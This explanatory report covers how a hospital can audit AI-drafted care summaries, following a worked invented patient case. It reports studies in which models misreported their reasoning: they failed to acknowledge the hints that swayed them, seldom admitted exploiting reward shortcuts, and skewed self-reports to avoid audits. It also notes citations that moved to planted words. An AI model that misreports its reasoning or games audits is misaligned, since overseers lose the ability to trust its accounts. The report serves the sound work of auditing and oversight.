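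The results of this classification task apply only partly to care summaries. Most of the rewordings changed the description of the case, which corresponds more to Mr A's notes than to his prompt. A forced choice among five options can also turn a slight shift in probability into a different answer, whereas a narrative can mention two possibilities. The researchers read the answers from the model's token probabilities, a method that Hua and colleagues identify as a source of exaggerated sensitivity. However, a narrative contains many claims, so more of its content could change.

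As with repeated runs, stability did not indicate accuracy. The model with the lowest share of unstable questions (15%) answered only 29% of that set correctly, where guessing would get about 20%.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones probably have. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt wording than people had believed. But *Brittlebench* (2026), which separates the effect of wording from the difficulty of the task, reports that leading models are sensitive to wording in much the same way as smaller open ones. A hospital can't settle this disagreement from the literature, but it could test how sensitive its own tool is by running its prompt and three paraphrases on a sample of files.

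*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice, but its own results are modest. Alkaeed tested five older models on 100 multiple-choice questions per condition and reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed. With separate samples of 100 questions, a difference as large as 99 versus 94 correct answers would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

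### When new wording changes the task

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline evidence of a difference between two kinds of tissue. Each model had to pick the 20 genes most likely to be genuine findings. At temperature zero, the models gave nearly identical lists in ten runs of the same prompt. Riasat then compared the lists from two similar prompts, dividing the number of shared genes by the number of distinct genes in both lists. The scores were

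- GPT-5.2: 17 ÷ 23 = 0.74
- Gemini 3: 3 ÷ 37 = 0.08
- Claude Opus 4.5: 20 ÷ 20 = 1.

Gemini chose 17 different genes when the prompt changed, which ten identical runs of one prompt would not have revealed. Riasat describes the two prompts as semantically equivalent, but their ranking instructions differed, so this isn't a failed paraphrase test. One instruction was to consider both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence. The other was to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat acknowledges that this may have shifted the criteria.

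A model that follows instructions could be expected to produce different lists, so Gemini's low score may be a good sign, and Claude's perfect score may mean it didn't follow them. Sorting the table by each rule would show how many genes the two lists should share. On another ranking prompt, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Ranking genes is very different from writing about a patient, but the test needs the same care in interpretation for both.

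Psychiatric risk scores raise a similar problem. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk that a patient would need hospital care. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant features, then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour or liking chocolate, five at a time. They also framed the request in four ways: neutral, logical, focused on human impact, and as a clinical expert's judgement. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

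The researchers measured how far adding the irrelevant details moved each patient's average score. On average, the logical framing gave the largest shifts and the clinical framing the smallest. By the researchers' corrected threshold, the shifts grew significantly with the number of details under all four framings for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

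Panda and colleagues also report that the first five details caused the largest jump, but part of that jump comes from the measure itself. Two averages of five runs differ by chance even when nothing has changed, and an absolute difference can't cancel out. If single scores vary normally with a standard deviation of σ, the expected difference is

σ × √(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.5σ.

A second batch of runs without the added details would have shown how much of the jump was chance. The framings also differed in more than wording, since the logical one told the model to set out causal relationships. A single risk score is more like the recommendation in S6 than like a factual sentence about Mr A. The coordinator could still borrow the method by adding to Mr A's notes that he likes chocolate, which shouldn't affect the model's recommendation about where he should live.

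### Evidence from written summaries

Paschali and colleagues studied connected text, which is closer to a care review. Six models wrote summaries for patients from 300 radiology reports and from altered versions of those reports. One prompt was a single sentence, and the other gave the model a role and detailed instructions on tone and content. Across 18,000 comparisons, the choice of prompt had no significant overall effect on faithfulness to the report or on unsupported content, but its effect differed between models. For reports in which the researchers had swapped clinical terms, the detailed prompt raised the share of Qwen 3's summaries with unsupported content from 61% to 71%, lowered Llama 3.1's from 66% to 61%, and barely changed GPT-5-mini's (30% to 28%).

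A hospital that changes a prompt to improve one model's output may therefore make another model's output worse. The study can't show which instruction mattered because the two prompts differed in several ways. Removing the detailed instructions one at a time would show the effect of each.

Prompts can also change the style of a text much more than its main content. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three small open models to rewrite hospital notes from a collection of 4.6 million. They compared their usual prompt, which asked for high-quality English, with five alternatives, including prompts for minimal changes, simpler English and substantial revision. The wording varied greatly between prompts, but the choice of prompt made very little difference to the clinical predictions of software trained on the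 rewritten notes.

Those predictions are a coarse test because they can stay the same even when many details are lost. In a check of 25 notes rewritten with the usual prompt, one model kept about 59% of the original facts and another about 81%. A summary could omit Mr A's wish to go home without affecting a prediction that he will return to hospital. Liu and colleagues also found that asking for high-quality English changed the text about as much as asking for a substantial revision, so an organisation that adds "high-quality" to a prompt may get more rewriting than it wanted.

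### Approving and retesting prompt changes

Deleting four words from the prompt changed Mr A's recommendation more than deleting any of his notes did. Editing the prompt changes the system, so an organisation should approve the edit and retest the system as it would for a new model version, even though the edit takes seconds.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that a prompt edit can pass testing and still reduce performance. In April 2026, the company tried to make its coding tool less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic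 withdrew the line four days after releasing it. Two other recent changes had affected different users at different times, which made the causes harder to separate.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. It also continues to test individual lines and has built software that makes prompt changes easier to review and audit. A hospital likewise needs to test prompt changes on a varied set of files.

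A prompt also needs to be retested when the model changes, because instructions that corrected an older model's habits may be useless or harmful in its successor. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic shortened the prompt because its newer Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions, and examples tend to constrain them.

For a care review, whoever proposes an edit to the prompt should write down which claims it should change and which should stay the same. The organisation then runs the old and new prompts on the same set of files, including difficult ones such as those with declined tests or patients who disagree with their families. Someone other than the proposer compares the claims and omissions and decides whether to approve the edit. A small group of staff can use the new version first, with the old one ready to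 restore. A spelling correction needs only a short test, but it should also get a new version number.

These controls achieve little if each staff member types a different request. The organisation can put the main instructions in a locked template and let staff add only what is specific to the patient. It can't lock the supplier's hidden instructions, so the contract should require notice of changes to them. Rerunning the same files every month might reveal a change the supplier didn't announce.

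The coordinator proposes a new prompt for Mr A's team: "Summarise the notes for the care review in under 200 words." She tests the two edits together because they might interact. Of 20 narratives, 17 mention that Mr A wants to go home and one recommends residential care, but all 20 still state that he could not manage stairs. She has to deal with that error and test the prompt on other patients' files before anyone approves it.

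## Testing the model's citations and stated reasons, and examining its internals

The coordinator found out what Mr A's recommendation depends on by changing the notes and the prompt and counting the results. Asking the model would be quicker, but its account may be wrong. Many drafting tools can cite a note after each sentence, give a reason when a user asks for one, or show some of the reasoning text behind an answer. The model generates all of this in much the same way as the narrative, so none of it is a log of how the narrative was produced.

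The account is still useful because a reviewer can test its predictions. If Mr A's repeated falls led the model to recommend residential care, the model should recommend it less often when the notes no longer describe repeated falls.

### Planting words to see whether a citation moves

A citation is faithful only if the model used the cited document, and the Joker example showed that a few copied words can move a citation to an unrelated passage. Khan and Bhuyan used Wallat and colleagues' test to measure how often this happens.

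1. The model receives a question and five passages, and has to end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes four consecutive words from a cited sentence (the four with the most characters) and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers the same question again. The passage it originally cited is still there, unchanged.
4. Software finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one, and checks whether it now cites the passage with the added words.

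The added words are usually just a fragment, so a model that cites the passage it used has no good reason to switch.

The test needs an unedited control because a model might have cited the second passage anyway. The effect of the planted words is

share of sentences citing the passage with the words added − share citing it without them.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

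| Question set | Type of passage | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web text | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate was zero in all four sets because removing the four words restored the original input. The model always picked the most probable token, so it gave the same answer again.

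The researchers also tested three search agents that others had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited significantly more faithfully than the original model. One did worse on the web texts, where its citations moved 5.9% of the time. The study could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 percentage points. The agents were also given fixed passages instead of searching for them, so the training might still help in normal use. But the rewards never depended on the citations, so there was little reason to expect the citations to improve.

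Another version of the test shows why the control matters. The software planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage in the new answer. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, those rates would have looked like overwhelming evidence of unfaithful citation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, they found an effect of 11 to 20 points, but only one of the four question sets was large enough for a reliable estimate.

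Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model may move its citation to the second passage, once the words are there, simply because it is obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. The rates also differ about fivefold between question sets, so they don't describe the model in general, let alone a larger or newer one. A hospital that uses a current commercial model has to run the test on that model with its own kind of notes.

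The coordinator tries it on Mr A's file. The results, like the rest of the case, are invented. She tells the model to end each sentence with the number of its source note, and it cites N4 for his walking. She then adds "walks 20 metres with" to the end of the GP's note. Her deployment runs at a temperature of 1, so the model might sometimes cite the GP's note even without the added words, and she has to measure how often it does. The walking sentence cites the GP's note in 6 of 20 narratives with the added words and in none of 20 without them. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. The citations can still help her find a supporting passage faster, but she shouldn't treat them as a record of where the model got its information.

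### Testing the reason for Mr A's recommendation

The coordinator goes back to the 14 original narratives that recommended residential care and asks the model in each conversation why it made that recommendation. In 12 of the 14 replies, the main reason given is that Mr A has fallen repeatedly. Only two mention the stairs. Most clinicians would probably find the repeated falls a convincing reason.

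When she deleted all of N3 earlier, the recommendation appeared in 10 of 20 narratives instead of 14, which was inconclusive. That deletion also removed the statement that he had no fracture. This time she deletes only "daughter reports two earlier falls this year", so the file describes a single fall. The model recommends residential care in 13 of 20 narratives.

The results therefore don't support the prediction. With only 20 runs of each version, the true effect of the deletion could range from 34 percentage points fewer recommendations to 24 points more, so the earlier falls may have some influence. But they are unlikely to matter as much as the physiotherapist's note, whose removal cut recommendations by 50 points. The model's explanation stressed the falls and mostly left out that note. Matton found both kinds of error in other models.

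If the care team copied "repeated falls" into Mr A's file as the reason for the recommendation, he might spend his time disputing his daughter's account of the falls. He would have a better chance of changing the result by pointing out that he had declined the stair test, not failed it.

### Whether changing the input is a fair test of a reason

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argued in July that tests of this kind are unsuitable for judging a language model's explanations. They give several grounds:

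- A model can give different answers to identical requests, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the deleted text.
- A model can react to trivial edits, such as a missing comma.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from training. Some models go on predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.
- Edited text can look unnatural, which may lead the model to refuse or to respond to some accidental feature of the editing.

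The coordinator can answer the first two objections with repeated runs and a harmless control edit, as with any altered note. The objection that the edited text is unnatural is harder to rule out, although deleting half a line from N3 still leaves an ordinary ward note.

Deleting parts of the notes can still be informative when the model relies on its training. Suppose the model recommended residential care for any 78-year-old who had fallen once, whatever else the notes contained. Deleting the earlier falls would not change the recommendation, and the coordinator would be right to conclude that it didn't depend on them. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree, writing that an explanation does not reflect the true basis of a decision if masking the features it cites leaves the prediction unchanged.

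Their strongest objection is that parts of the input don't act independently. The model might recommend residential care because of repeated falls or because of trouble with stairs, with each reason sufficient. Deleting one would then have no effect, even though the model had used both. The earlier results count against this in Mr A's case. When the coordinator removed N4 and left the falls in, the recommendation dropped to 4 of 20. If the falls had been sufficient without the stairs, the recommendation would have stayed common.

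A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. If the recommendation had become rare without the earlier falls, the result would have been consistent with the model's stated reason, but that reason could still have left out the influence of the stairs, Mr A's age or the instruction to make a recommendation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation together with the answer can change the answer. The coordinator avoided this by asking afterwards. But the model's context then included the finished narrative, with its sentence about two earlier falls, and the model may have picked out whatever looked like a good reason.

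Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to evaluate explanations as arguments. Mr A's team could discuss whether two earlier falls justify residential care without assuming that the falls had influenced the model. This is a sensible use of the model's stated reasons, provided that nobody records them as the cause of the recommendation. The researchers still consider faithfulness important, and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

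A supplier's faithfulness score may not be conclusive, even if it measures the model's explanations and not just agreement with the notes. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that two published measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially on how to rank models' explanations.

### Choosing which reasons to check

Testing every possible reason would take too many runs, so a reviewer has to choose which ones to test. Testing only the reasons the model gives can reward it for leaving others out, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in October 2026 in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*.

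In one set-up, a model answers a question and then rates the influence of each factor in the input on that answer with a number p between 0 and 1. An auditor replaces the factor several times and records D, the share of replacements that change the answer. The model loses (p − D)² points for each factor the auditor checks.

Because the auditor tries only a few replacements, D is partly a matter of chance. Suppose a factor truly changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three replacements. A model that truthfully reports 0.5 still loses an average of

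0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.083

points. If the auditor checks only the factors that the model reports as important, the model can avoid this loss by reporting 0.

Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always chose the best-scoring report. When the number of checks rose with the reported importance, the agent reported the measured influence for 63.1% of the factors and 0 for the rest. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked led the agent to exaggerate factors that had no influence. When the choice of checks didn't depend on the report, every report was truthful. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report made about 98% of reports truthful, without increasing the total number of checks.

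Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families followed the same incentives almost every time when the prompt listed the expected score for each possible report. Without that list, they adapted to the incentives much less. The model that wrote about Mr A is therefore unlikely to have left out the stairs to avoid a check, especially as nobody was scoring it. The incentive could matter more if a supplier trained a model on the results of such audits.

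Checking some factors independently is useful even if no model ever responds to the incentive. If the coordinator had tested only the repeated falls, she would have learned that the stated reason was doubtful but not that the stair test mattered. An organisation could test a fixed list of factors in every system, such as the patient's sex, whether they live alone and whether they declined any tests, and add one or two others at random.

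### What reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text seems like better evidence than a reason given afterwards, because the model writes it first and draws on it for the answer. Researchers usually test it by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. Where the hint changed the answer, a complete account of the reasoning would mention it.

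*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the best-known results, which Chen, Benton and colleagues published in 2025. When hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a related experiment, models learned in training to use hints as a shortcut to rewards, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in a total of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced them. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. If a care coordinator mentions in the prompt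 that the family favours residential care, she can't count on the reasoning text to show that this influenced the model.

These percentages depend on the method used to judge whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model may also acknowledge something in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both the reasoning and the answer for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed an open-weight model's answer.

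| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A reader of the answers alone would have seen the hint in 33% of cases, compared with 88% for a reader of the reasoning text. But a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, even without a statement that the model relied on it, so the 88% is probably too high as a measure of honest explanation.

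Reasoning text can be worth reading even though it doesn't show everything the model computes. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can still be informative for monitoring. If the text behind Mr A's narrative had contained "cannot climb stairs, so cannot live at home", the coordinator would have found the physiotherapist's note much sooner. She would still have needed to remove the note to confirm that it influenced the narrative. The absence of such a sentence would be weak evidence that the stairs didn't matter.

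All these experiments used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, and many influences on a care summary are less obvious. The results also don't apply directly to the newest commercial models. Outsiders can't repeat the test on those models in the same way, because the providers don't release the full text of the models' reasoning.

### What providers let customers read

The differences between providers are clear from Anthropic's and Mistral AI's developer pages, Google's Gemini guide, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

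| Model | Full reasoning text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer Claude models | Never returned | On request |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Never returned | On request, where the model supports it |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Not returned | On request |
| DeepSeek's models in thinking mode | Returned in a separate field | – |
| Mistral Small and Medium 3.5 at high reasoning effort | Returned before the answer | – |
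| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | Available to whoever runs the model | – |

The first three providers give an organisation nothing to read unless it asks for summaries, so it should request them before the first real draft. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can get summaries.

A summary can also leave things out. If it doesn't mention the stairs, either the model never wrote about them or the summary omitted them. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a customer can't compare them with the original. The company also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back in longer conversations. A hospital could keep this copy in its record but couldn't read it.

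Prompting a model to write out its reasoning in the answer does not avoid these limits. Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse such requests, and any reasoning a model did write out would itself need to be tested.

### Tracing citations through a model's components

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for the parts that produce a behaviour. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and blocks called MLPs process each token separately.

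*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, decides whether to add a citation. The model was given the same question twice, each time with a document and instructions to cite it only if it was relevant. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the other included an irrelevant document of similar structure.

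They then used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into the same place in the other. After each copy they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. The score for a component is

(preference after the copy − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document).

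Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, which means that copying them restores half of the difference.

The process they found starts with the name "Uganda". The first layer strengthens the model's representation of the name where it appears in the document, and this information passes to the same name in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, but replacing the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Corrupting certain attention heads removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but the components that helped restore it typically recovered only 10% to 30% each. The model seems to cite only when several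 conditions are met.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow cue, whether the same name appears in the question and the document. They had expected a faithful citation to depend on the activations at the answer ("Kampala"), but those were not among the most decisive. They suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites a document may run alongside the one that produces the answer. This is a hypothesis, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer and so could not see how far the two processes overlap.

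The results are consistent with the planted-phrase test, in which matching words were enough to produce a citation. However, the two studies used different models, and neither shows that the same components caused both results.

The researchers also checked that the components they had found control citing. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening the ones that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, strengthening the components raised the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations from 4 to 124, which is still less than 2% of the questions.

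This is good evidence about one small model answering short factual questions. It does not yet provide a way to tell whether a particular citation is faithful, which van Dort and Heuss leave for future work. If other models also match names, their citations may be least reliable in files where every document concerns the same person. All five of Mr A's notes are about him, so his name can't help a model choose between them.

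### Mapping the computation behind one answer

Activation patching tests components that researchers have already singled out. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the whole path from a prompt to a piece of output, which is closer to what a reviewer of one narrative would want. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, explains the best-known version. Researchers build a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for simpler parts made up of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a place name. Software then draws a graph linking the words of the prompt to the active features, and those features to the output.

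*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of an arrow in such a graph as

A = a × w,

where a is how active the first feature is and w is its influence on the next feature or on the output. If a feature for difficulty with stairs had an activation of 2 and an influence of 0.3 on the word "residential", the arrow between them would have a weight of 0.6. A similar feature for repeated falls might have a weight of 0.1. A graph like this would be a much more direct check on the model's stated reason than counting narratives. The paper applies the idea to reasoning text, tracing selected words and looking for discrepancies between what a model wrote and what it computed.

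Circuit tracing relies on a replacement model that only approximates the original, so the graph may cover only part of what happened. The graphs can also be so large that researchers have to prune them or group their parts to understand them, and pruning could remove a weak but important influence. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that groups the parts and writes a plain-language description of each group. This saves a lot of work, but a specialist still has to check the descriptions.

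Text length is another obstacle to circuit tracing. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used the method to look for errors in computer code written by a model with 2 billion parameters. It kept up to 8,192 features in each graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. Mr A's notes and prompt would fit, at about 320 characters, but tracing S6 would also mean processing the five sentences the model wrote before it, for a total of about 580. A system prompt or a page of reasoning text would far exceed the limit. Other studies may handle longer texts, but an ordinary case file runs to many pages.

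Both methods need the model's parameters and its intermediate calculations. The kind of circuit tracing in the November review also needs a replacement trained for that exact model. A hospital that rents a commercial model has none of these. It could hire specialists to study an open-weight model, but the results would not necessarily apply to the model that writes its summaries.

The coordinator can therefore do little with internal methods when she reviews Mr A's narrative. She can ask the supplier whether anyone has tested how its model chooses citations, on which version, and with documents as long as hers. If the supplier offers a graph to explain S6, she can ask how much of the computation the graph covers and compare the graph with her own counts. If it showed almost no weight on the physiotherapist's note, that would be hard to reconcile with her finding that the recommendation's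 count fell from 14 to 4 when the note was left out.

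## Showing reviewers the evidence and recording their decision

The coordinator has spent days on Mr A's file, but most narratives will get a few minutes from a reviewer with other work to do. That reviewer's chance of catching an error depends partly on what the screen shows beside the text.

### Full source, passages or an explanation

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people judge answers extracted by AI. They recruited 162 members of the US public and assigned 54 at random to each kind of help. Everyone judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The system's own answers had all been correct, so the researchers had a model write plausible false ones.

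One group could open the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by keyword, and the last saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| Result | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
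| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Participants were faster with passages than with the full article. The effect size (d), which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants, was 0.62, and 0.8 is usually considered large. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but the share of answers accepted did. A perfect reader would have accepted about 70% of the answers, while people with explanations accepted 86.5%. The effect size for acceptance was 1.34 compared with the full article and 1.90 compared with passages.

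The last row of the table follows from the two above it. If people accept a share A of all answers and judge a share C correctly, and 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers they accept is

½ × [1 + (A − C) ÷ 0.3].

For the explanation group this gives ½ × (1 + 0.057 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.60. The figures are approximate because 30% was an average. They are consistent with the researchers' direct comparison, in which people with explanations were much worse at spotting wrong answers than people with the article (d = 1.18) or passages (d = 1.78). Overall accuracy did not show this because the explanation group also accepted nearly all the correct answers.

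The test conditions put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They had also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was right. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. But a supplier's tool could easily produce one-sided explanations, and staff might not notice their effect. Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the passages, but they placed more trust in the AI that had supposedly written the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

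When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, though that gap could be chance. A care review is more like a summary than a single fact, so a sensible screen would show the closest passage beside each claim and open the whole note with one click. This would work much like the click-to-inspect tool for medical records, but without classing anything as verified. With "declined the stair test" next to S4, the coordinator would probably see the error at once. She would still have to read the notes for omissions, because a screen organised around the narrative's claims has no entry for a fact the narrative leaves out.

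### Over-reliance among professionals

People recruited online may care less about errors than clinicians do, but expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real systems make far fewer errors than this, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

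Training may not be enough either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

Reviewers can also be misled when a tool fails to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually error-filled set of cases, but a tool that highlights doubtful claims in a narrative might likewise make reviewers miss problems in the claims it leaves unmarked. The coordinator can guard against this by reading the notes and writing down the important facts before she looks at the narrative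 or any automatic flags.

### Finding the way through a large file

With 60 documents instead of five, a reviewer also has to work out where to look. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether arranging the documents as a map would help. Eighteen people checked summaries of 60 news documents using three layouts in turn, all with the same claim labels and highlighted evidence.

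People given a plain list of documents got an average of 6.3 out of ten tasks right in 12.3 minutes. When the position of each document showed which part of the summary it related to, they got 8.6 right in 8.2 minutes. People also got 8.6 right when the documents were grouped by similarity, but they were not significantly faster than with the list.

The improvement came mainly from tasks such as identifying the topics in the collection and estimating how many documents covered them. Each collection mixed two unrelated subjects, such as crime and sport, which probably made the topics easier to separate on a map than they would be in one patient's file. The layouts showed no clear difference in helping people find contradicted or unsupported claims. A map might show that a summary leaves out all the social worker's notes, but it would not help a reviewer notice that "declined" had become "could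 not".

### What clinicians check and change

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least weekly to write clinical documents. They reported checking an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them (64%) had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

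People who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported checking less (a rank correlation of −0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the rest. A single survey can't show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who check less find fewer reasons for distrust. It also can't show whether staff sensibly skimmed low-risk documents or had become complacent. Since people tend to overstate their diligence, the true share of outputs checked may be below 70%.

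If the organisation keeps the drafts, edits are better evidence of reviewers' behaviour than a survey. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some passages counted in more than one category. Clinicians also made statements less certain, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to".

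Some edits could introduce errors. Clinicians often removed phrases showing that a statement came from the patient, such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". If the statement stays in the note, the edit creates the same fault as in S3. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Their sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

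They recommend replacing the general instruction to review the draft with a fixed routine that covers medication names and doses, test details, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. A care team could add the patient's wishes and any test the patient declined.

### Why few edits are hard to interpret

If the coordinator signs 50 narratives in a month and changes only three, the drafts may have been good, or she may have stopped reading them. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about clinicians' edits in general. EFF asks whether police officers revise AI drafts or rubber-stamp them, which nobody can tell if the software discards the draft.

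Frequent edits don't prove careful reading either. Someone who polished the wording of S1 and left S4 alone would still appear in the log as an active editor. Edits can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the disagreements were due to human errors. When a reviewer disagrees with a draft on something important, a second person should check the source and decide.

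Reading times give limited evidence of whether reviewers read carefully. Fifty signatures at ten seconds each would be hard to defend as careful review, but a document can also stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an organisation needs to test them on documents whose errors it already knows.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

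A colleague takes copies of old narratives, adds 20 errors and asks the coordinator to check the copies against their notes. She finds 14 of the 20, a detection rate of 70%. She also finds 6 real errors that nobody had planted. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the number of real errors present was about

6 ÷ (14 ÷ 20) ≈ 8.6,

so she probably missed two or three.

This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they were only half as easy, her detection rate for them would be 35%, and the 6 she found would imply about 17 in total. Even if the assumption holds, finding 14 of the 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from 48% to 85%, which implies about 7 to 13 real errors.

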